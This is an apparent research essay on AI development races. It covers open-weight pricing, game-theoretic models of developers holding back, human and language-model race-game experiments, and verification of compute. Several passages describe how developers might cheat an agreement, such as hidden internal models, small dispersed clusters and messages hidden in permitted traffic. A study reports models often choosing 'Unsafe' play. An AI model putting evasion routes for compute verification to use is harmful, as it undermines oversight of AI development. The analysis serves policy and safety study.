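| The prize falls by two-thirds | 8% | 49% |
| The prize and every developer's business fall by the same proportion | 50% | 75% |
| Every developer's business falls by two-thirds, but the prize does not | 95% | 81% |
| A fourth developer joins | 95% | 81% |

(The 95% is a ceiling, since developers in the model always spend 5% of their compute on safety.)

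So in this model of the race, free AI models slow it if they mainly reduce what the winner gains, and speed it up if they mainly reduce what everyone else earns. If they reduce both equally, developers earn less but race just as hard. When free models also bring in a fourth developer, Gan's racing condition implies that the prize has to fall by about 37% to keep the pace unchanged.

### Who publishes

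Whether free models stay close to the frontier depends on why companies publish them. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each team cares about its progress relative to its best rival. A team that publishes its model gains outside contributors and a reputation that helps it recruit, but its rivals also learn from the model. The team publishes if its gain is larger than the improvement in its best rival's position.

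This gives teams that are behind more reason to publish. Suppose three teams have progress scores of 100, 95 and 70. If the leader publishes, it gains 5 but its closest rival gains 12, turning a lead of 5 into a deficit of 2. If the last team publishes, it also gains 5, but the leader learns little from a weaker model and gains only 2. The middle team gains 8 and moves into first place with 103. The last team is now 28 points behind first place instead of 30, so publishing has helped it.

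It could do slightly better by publishing less. If it publishes only enough to produce five-sixths of these gains, its two rivals end up level at 101.7 and it is 27.5 behind. Publishing any more would help the middle team more than it would help the publisher. Mladenovic and colleagues allow for partial publication of this kind and give open weights as an example, since companies that publish weights can still keep their training data and code private.

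In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data from Hugging Face to estimate that the immediate benefits of publishing a model openly cover less than half the immediate costs. In their account, companies publish anyway because they learn from what outside developers do with the model and use this to improve the next one. They also cite earlier evidence that the incentive to publish weakens as models approach the frontier.

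Meta's releases in October 2026 fit both accounts. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta kept its frontier model, Muse Wonder, closed and three days later published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. If followers stop publishing when they get close to the frontier, free models will keep shortening leads but may never eliminate them, in which case closed developers would always have some lead to compete for.

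### If every developer published everything at once

Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer immediately publishes all its findings about making models more capable, so they all share one frontier. A developer that does more research speeds up everyone's progress, so it can't get ahead of its rivals. Each developer has the same chance of winning the prize however fast it works.

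Publication also makes each developer take full account of the danger. In an ordinary race between three developers, one that arrives a month earlier gets the whole benefit of that month but counts only a third of the added danger. With a shared frontier, the same extra research makes all three arrive only a third of a month earlier. The developer then gets a third of the benefit and causes a third of the danger, so it weighs them correctly.

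The developers therefore slow down as much as they would under a common rule, to an average research share of 0.06% in the 75% scenario.

Real releases fall short of this ideal in three ways:

- They come late. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. Closed developers may keep their findings private for months, and a three-month head start would multiply a developer's odds against any one rival by about 1.25 in the model.
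- Developers keep some research private. Even a company that publishes weights need not reveal the failed experiments and training methods that produced them, and private findings give it a way to get ahead.
- Foreign rivals can use the findings too. The model covers developers in one country, so a government could remove the race at home while helping competitors abroad. Limiting publication to domestic companies would require some way to keep the findings from leaking.

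The model also assumes that research has no separate cost. In reality, each developer would be tempted to let the others pay for findings it could read for free. Gan considers catastrophes caused by AI that people fail to control, but not the harm people could do by downloading a powerful AI model and misusing it, which full publication could make more likely.

Today's open-weight releases are a poor test of the ideal because they come mostly from developers that trail the leaders, while the leaders keep their best models and methods private.

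### Prices and market share

In July 2026, a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Customers responded by dividing their work among models. The coding company Cursor calculated that building a web browser would cost just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 together. The legal software company Harvey gave tasks to GLM-5.2 first and used Fable 5 only for the hard ones, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026).

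When Kimi K3 came out, Chinese open-weight models already held the top five places on OpenRouter by tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. One investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Suppose a customer that used only Fable moves 95% of its output to DeepSeek V4-Pro. At July's prices, the customer's bill for output would fall by 93%, and Anthropic's revenue from that customer would fall by 95%. Anthropic's share of the customer's tokens would fall to 5%, but its share of the customer's spending would fall only to 75%, which greatly understates the lost revenue.

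The available figures on spending come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Menlo surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models at 40%. The survey preceded Kimi K3, so it can't show whether customers have switched since.

Closed developers kept some prices high but reduced others. The same preview lists Fable 5.1, which came out after Kimi K3, at $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Fable in July. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is between 3% and 4% of its third-quarter revenue. Patience argues that open-weight models can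 set prices without winning much of the market, because a customer can use a cheaper alternative as leverage in negotiations without ever switching to it.

Customers also have to pay to run open-weight models. If running one costs a customer *c*, a closed developer can charge *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) + *c*. A shortage of chips raises *c*, which helps protect the closed developer's prices. 钛媒体's *Kimi K3 时刻* argues that Kimi K3 had no advantage in value for money or speed when it came out, because computing capacity was scarce.

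Closed rivals can end a lead before any free model does. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and that OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. First place on LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences, changed hands 21 times in 39 months. The top four companies were within 25 points of one another, a gap at which users would prefer the higher-ranked model only about 54% of the time. Prices also fall as hardware and methods improve, so free models account for only part of the decline. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) puts the decline at a factor of 10 a year for a given level of ability, or about 44% every three months.

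### Revenue and spending after R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value. Investors seem to have expected cheap, freely available models to reduce demand for chips. But capital spending at the four largest American cloud and internet companies rose by nearly two-thirds that year. Those companies also build data centres to serve customers, so the increase doesn't show that closed developers raced harder because of R1.

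Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks into the third quarter of 2026. Revenue at both leading closed developers grew by nearly half in that quarter:

| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The OpenAI figures come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

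Anthropic's growth slowed sharply from 144% in the previous quarter. Kimi K3 may have contributed, but OpenAI was also winning business with new models and "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Costs explain more of the fall in Anthropic's margin than prices do. Nolan reports that the company had to rent computing power on expensive short-term contracts. One quarter is also too short to show the full effect of Kimi K3, because large customers need time to change suppliers.

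Neither company reduced its spending. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and by at least 46% even without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It has committed to spending another $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. OpenAI's adjusted loss widened even as its margin improved (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Sustained spending is what the pricing model predicts for a developer that still earns a return on its next upgrade, but anyone would also expect it in a market growing by half in three months, whatever free models did. In the value-of-a-lead calculation, yearly spending depends on *m*, the extra profit from a month of being ahead, and a growing market can raise *m* even as the lead gets shorter.

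One Chinese developer, 01.AI, left the race after a price war. In May 2024, DeepSeek cut its price to about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's, and within two weeks Alibaba had cut its prices by 97% and Baidu had made its main models free. Start-ups had no cloud business to make up the losses, and 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models in January 2025. The remaining developers later raised their prices, and Moonshot now charges as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet. 心怡 argues that the price war drove out the companies that couldn't afford it and let the others charge more.

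Sellers of computing benefit from free models, because people still need chips to run them. Spending on data centres could therefore keep rising even if free models led closed developers to spend less on training. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting open weights. Microsoft and Meta signed it, while OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials in Washington about Chinese open models. OpenAI later signed the letter too.

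Anthropic plans to make its research faster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in its prospectus, the company describes automating AI research as central to its business and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with this plan would respond to a shorter lead by putting more computing into research, the activity that a slowdown agreement would most need to limit.

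## Can rivals hold each other back without an enforcer?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes do without an enforcer. Each can hold back for as long as the others do, and the prospect of a renewed race may deter all of them from cheating. Gan's split of the danger between the contest and the hazard externality leaves out this deterrent, because developers in Gan's model choose their pace only once.

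### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose two developers decide each month whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets *R* a month. A developer that cheats gets *T* a month until the other finds out, after which both race permanently and each gets *P* a month. The detection lag, *L*, is the number of months between the start of the violation and its discovery. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next month is worth today.

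Restraint is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth [*T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*]/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good when

δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right-hand side is one half. Restraint then holds with a detection lag of up to 13 months if the discount factor is 0.95, but only up to 6 months if it is 0.9.

Interest rates alone can't justify discount factors this low. At Gan's rate of 0.25% a month, restraint would hold even if cheating went undetected for 23 years. A factor of 0.95 makes sense if the race also has about a 5% chance of ending each month, for instance because one developer gains an unbeatable lead. Nobody can punish cheating after that, so developers need to detect it faster as they come to think the end is near. A known end date would be worse still, because both developers would cheat in the last month,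 which would leave no threat to prevent cheating in the month before, and so on back to the start.

Racing forever is also a drastic response, especially if the evidence of cheating turns out to be wrong. The developers could instead race for a fixed time and then go back to holding back. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment has to last this long:

| Detection lag | Shortest race that deters cheating |
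|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 38 months |

All these figures assume that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as the other developer responds. If the cheater keeps a lead that makes the renewed race worth 2.5 a month to it instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag falls from 13 months to 4. If the lead makes the race worth more than 3 a month, the threat of a race does not deter cheating, however quickly the rival finds out.

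### Pacing behind a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities build up over time, so leads persist. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can strike only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove this danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until it rises to their level.

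A firm's profit is proportional to exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- Level firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
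- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead picks the most profitable moment to slow down and let its rival draw level. If waiting would cost too much, it keeps racing.

The equilibrium strategies depend on the hazard. In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to a constant λ as soon as a firm passes the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so they prefer racing when λ is smaller than that. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races no matter what. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth and avoids λ until the rival catches up. It slows down only if λ is larger than (1 − *g*)α. Between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

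To put numbers on this, let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2. A year at full speed then raises a firm's own profit by 49% and lowers its rival's by 18%. The cutoffs, converted into yearly chances of catastrophe, are as follows:

| Speed of safety progress | Firms can only race if the risk is below | Racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Half the firms' top speed | 10% | 18% |
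| Four-fifths | 4% | 8% |
| Nine-tenths | 2% | 4% |

Between the cutoffs the firms are in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if two firms are level, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 40 cents in total if they pace forever and about 34 cents if they race. These values are low because the example discounts the future very heavily. A leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down first if its rival is determined to race.

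Starting late makes pacing harder. Firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months, assuming the same α and β, a hazard of 0.15 a year, a discount rate of 25% a year and safety moving at half speed. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing even under the pacing strategy.

Fast profit growth also makes pacing harder. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. If better models had caused all of that growth, and safety moved at half speed, firms would prefer racing together to pacing unless racing carried a risk of more than 50% a year, for as long as the growth lasted. That overstates the problem, because some of the growth came from customers adopting existing models and because firms in the model care only about their profits. Executives who feared for their lives would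 accept pacing at a lower risk.

### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Whether it can eliminate the racing equilibrium depends on how the hazard begins. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, fast enough safety progress leaves pacing as the only equilibrium, because both cutoffs fall towards zero as *g* approaches 1.

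The result is different if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Racing firms move ahead of safety research at speed 1 − *g*, so the hazard rises slowly when safety research moves almost as fast as they do. Faster safety research then reduces both the danger and the reward of racing. If the hazard rises by κ for each unit of distance and *r* is the discount rate, racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below 1 when κ is at most α(*r* − α + β), meaning that firms that expect each other to race will do so.

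Fudenberg and Koh also treat the speed of safety progress, *g*, as given. But developers who hold back on capabilities can move staff and chips to safety, which could raise *g*. That would help pacing more than their model suggests.

### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each firm immediately sees how capable its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only at release, *L* months after development. A cheater can then race for *L* months while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival responds, the cheater is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival can't close the gap because both now race at full speed.

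Pacing is then impossible below the lower cutoff whatever the lag, and possible above the upper one whatever the lag. Between them, it survives only up to a maximum lag. With α at 0.4, β at 0.2, a discount rate of 25% and safety at half speed, a constant hazard gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 8 months |
| 0.12 | 17 months |
| 0.15 | 49 months |

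If profits, discounting and the hazard all moved four times as fast, the limits would be a quarter as long, or about 2, 4 and 12 months.

Real lags are long enough for this to matter. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days before Fable 5's release. A lag of two to four months could break an agreement in the faster example, though it would be harmless in the slower one.

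The model probably understates the temptation to cheat, because in it a hidden AI system gives its developer no benefit until release. Developers already use unreleased systems for research, so a cheater could gain more than (1 − *g*)*L* before anyone noticed.

Developers may also keep some models for internal use and never release them, and a rival that relied on public releases would never learn of these models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it.

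The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes to deal with this by changing Amodei's waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposes that a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Rivals would then see every model before it could contribute to the next one. But if a model were too dangerous to release, its developer could not use it to build the next one either, and this would give the developer a strong reason to release it anyway or break the rule.

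Outside evaluators can see a model that hasn't been publicly released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag, and monitoring chips might do the same. METR's exercise was a pilot covering a single month, and participation was voluntary, so a developer that planned to cheat could have declined.

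### When faster news makes things worse

Faster detection doesn't always help rivals stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot resume racing once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means each firm has less to lose by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

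In the paper's main example, each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can both stop at the start. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when news takes less than 0.6 periods.

In the example, this exception arises only when each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. If firms think the chance is higher, faster news never leaves them worse off.

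Stopping on an agreed date also requires less trust than stopping first. If news takes two periods to arrive, both firms will stop on a common date when each thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the other is rational. For a firm to stop first, it must put that chance at about 17% or more. These thresholds are low because racing in the example carries a 63% chance of disaster in each period, but an agreed date still requires less trust when racing is less dangerous.

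### People in a race game

Unlike people, the players in these models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants as rival companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced their company by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned the player more that round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

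The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

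The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round, along with how often people chose Unsafe after the first round:

| Maximum setback risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

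At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, so the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to be Safe. If players had to make one choice for the whole race, Safe would be the better bet at 60% only for someone at least 68% sure that the rival would be Safe, whereas at 90% being 3% sure would be enough. People should therefore have been far more careful at 90% than at 60%, but Fernández Domingos and Han, who had registered this comparison in advance, found that players chose Unsafe just as often. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

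This may be partly because players can cheat a little. Against a rival who is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race by half a step. Even at 90%, that player has only about a 12% chance of a setback and expects to earn about 97 instead of 59. Because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, a small violation can earn more than a large one.

The clearest pattern in the data is that players copied each other. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the round before. Players were also more likely to choose Safe if their rival had just done so.

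The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about a third higher for each step the player was behind. That estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that the results do not establish cause and effect.

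The difference between the 10% group and the others is also uncertain. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves and recorded 60 sequences of choices from each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. It was 56% for people, but individuals varied widely, while most of the models stuck to a few patterns.

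Models with similar averages could also respond to different things. Opus 5 responded to danger much more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was whether it was ahead or behind.

A sentence in the prompt could outweigh all of this. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers let AI agents make competitive decisions for them, the agents' instructions may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

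It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### From the game to the companies

These games are a poor basis for predicting what AI companies will do. The human players were anonymous strangers competing for £2 over about nine rounds, and they couldn't talk to each other. Company boards deliberate for months, have reputations to protect and can negotiate in public. Also, only a winner in the game could suffer a setback, and only from its own choices, so the experiment can't show whether people hold back to avoid a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

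The copying is more relevant, because restraint without an enforcer depends on it. If executives also copy their rivals, one company's visible caution or recklessness could spread. But the players saw what their rivals had done at the end of every round, whereas Anthropic's rivals would have had to wait at least six weeks to respond to Mythos Preview if they had relied on its public announcement.

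## Can computing power be counted and its use checked?

Most proposals for letting rivals see each other's moves sooner start with computing power, because outsiders can find and count it more easily than any other part of AI development. Chips can't be copied, unlike training methods and model weights, which a rival can copy without leaving a trace.

Few companies can make AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting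 cooling. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once for weeks or months.

The idea of using these facts to police AI training in detail goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model. Under Shavit's plan, chips would copy the model weights in their memory at random moments and record a hash, a short code that matches only that copy. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data and settings, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and check whether it produces the copied weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, because an owner could otherwise train on chips that inspectors did not know about.

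*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer could in principle expose a violation, so a violator would have to evade all six. The layers that rely on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

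### Counting chips

New chips are easier to count than existing ones. Inspectors could watch the few plants that make processors and memory for AI chips, record each chip's serial number, and follow it until someone installs it in a declared data centre. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years. No international register of AI chips exists yet. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government track where American chips are sold.

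Governments could require owners of chips already sold to report them, then compare the reports with several years of sales records. Tracking software could help keep the resulting register accurate. Nvidia is introducing location checks for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, using a tool that covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which building. Tracking software works better against smugglers than against governments, which may be able to tamper with the chips.

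The main weakness of any count is the chips that have already left the factories. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the plan needs, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Inspectors therefore cannot be sure of detecting a training run small enough to be done on those missing chips alone.

Smuggling makes that limit uncertain. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so the smuggled chips will matter less over time if governments stop further smuggling. Responding to a similar argument, Scher and colleagues say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total becomes.

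Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records can't show how many chips Huawei has produced in Chinese factories, so the United States would have to send inspectors into those factories or rely on intelligence estimates. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described China's supply chain as "emerging" and thought that monitoring existing production was feasible. Inspectors will have more places to watch if China builds more plants before an agreement.

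### Finding undeclared sites

How much a few missing chips matter depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that limit in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The same chips would need nearly five years for a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example used earlier for a large modern model. A hidden stock of 1,000 chips could therefore break a strict cap within a month, but would hardly threaten a cap set near the frontier. And 1,000 chips is only 1% of the lower estimate of the number smuggled into China.

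Scher and colleagues compare how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with how soon governments should aim to register them after an agreement begins. They assume the chips use a faster, less precise number format, so their times are shorter than the 29 days above.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it | Usefulness of satellite images to foreign inspectors |
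|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Little or none |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little or none |

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their substations and detect their waste heat, and inspectors could visit every building with an unexplained demand for electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest checking aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as large data centres, to make sure that nobody has converted one into a data centre. But 1,000 H100s draw only 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which an ordinary factory might use. Investigators looking for a cluster that small would depend mostly on sales records, informers and surveillance of the black market.

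Governments already have satellites and spies, so these methods are closer to ready than most of the technical ones. But IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its help, which suggests that the agencies can't yet do this well enough.

A government can find small clusters at home far more easily than foreign inspectors can, because it can compel companies to hand over records and can search their buildings. These powers help against companies and criminals but not against a government that hides its own project, since that government controls the records. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what superintelligence could do.

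An operator could also spread one run over many small sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange a lot of data, so distance slows it down, but better methods could reduce the delay. Inspectors would then have to add up the work of clusters that each looked harmless. Shavit describes a similar problem, in which several owners each contribute a few chips to a shared run. An international inspectorate could treat all the world's owners as one, but it would have to inspect many more chips.

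Baker and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP can be much smaller than that, so their six layers of verification might not detect it even if they all worked as planned.

### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the operator's secrets, such as model weights or customers' data. Four technical methods could help:

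| Method | What inspectors would check | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Signed logs of the chip's own activity | Basic security features are common, but probably can't resist a determined state | Each country has to trust the other's chip suppliers |
| Network taps | Data travelling between chips, or in and out of the data centre | Designs and an early pilot | Permitted traffic can carry hidden messages |
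| Electrical sensors | Whether power or current fits the declared work | Tests on individual chips | An operator may corrupt the recordings used for comparison |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether the declared job produces the recorded result | Successful tests and an early pilot | It can't reveal jobs the operator never declared |

Re-running relies on simple statistics. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors later choose some at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If a share *q* of the recorded work is illicit, *n* samples include at least one illicit job with probability

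1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1% of a data centre's work is illicit, 300 random samples have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one illicit piece of work. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference to this chance, so inspectors could check a huge site with the same number of samples.

If only 0.1% of the work is illicit, inspectors who check 300 samples have just a 26% chance of finding any of it, and they need about 3,000 samples to reach 95%. But a cheat who uses fewer chips also needs more time. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 0.1% is 100 chips, which would take 289 days. Inspectors who check 300 samples every 29 days would have checked 3,000 by then, giving them a 95% chance of finding the run. Shavit likewise finds that stretching out a run hardly helps an owner escape inspections of the chips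 themselves.

Smaller training runs take much more work to catch. On Shavit's assumptions, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among 100,000 H100s. For a run the size of GPT-3's in 2020, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they would have to examine 24,300. Shavit also calculated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about ten times as many inspections, or about 2,300 inspectors.

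The sampling calculation assumes that a check always detects illicit work and never flags honest work. If it detected illicit work only half the time, the chance of finding a 1% violation with 300 samples would fall from 95% to 78%. If honest work failed the check once in 1,000 times, 300 samples would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

False accusations are a risk because AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in how they do them can change the result. A cheat could also blame a mismatch on these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that current software for running models can reproduce outputs exactly if the inspector knows the key conditions of the original run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check training. It divides a job into blocks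 that checkers can recompute separately, and accepts small numerical differences.

Re-running declared jobs can confirm that they are real, but not that they are the only jobs. To detect undeclared jobs, inspectors need to measure what goes through the cables or how much electricity the chips use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a gateway that captures all the data entering and leaving a cluster for later checking. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

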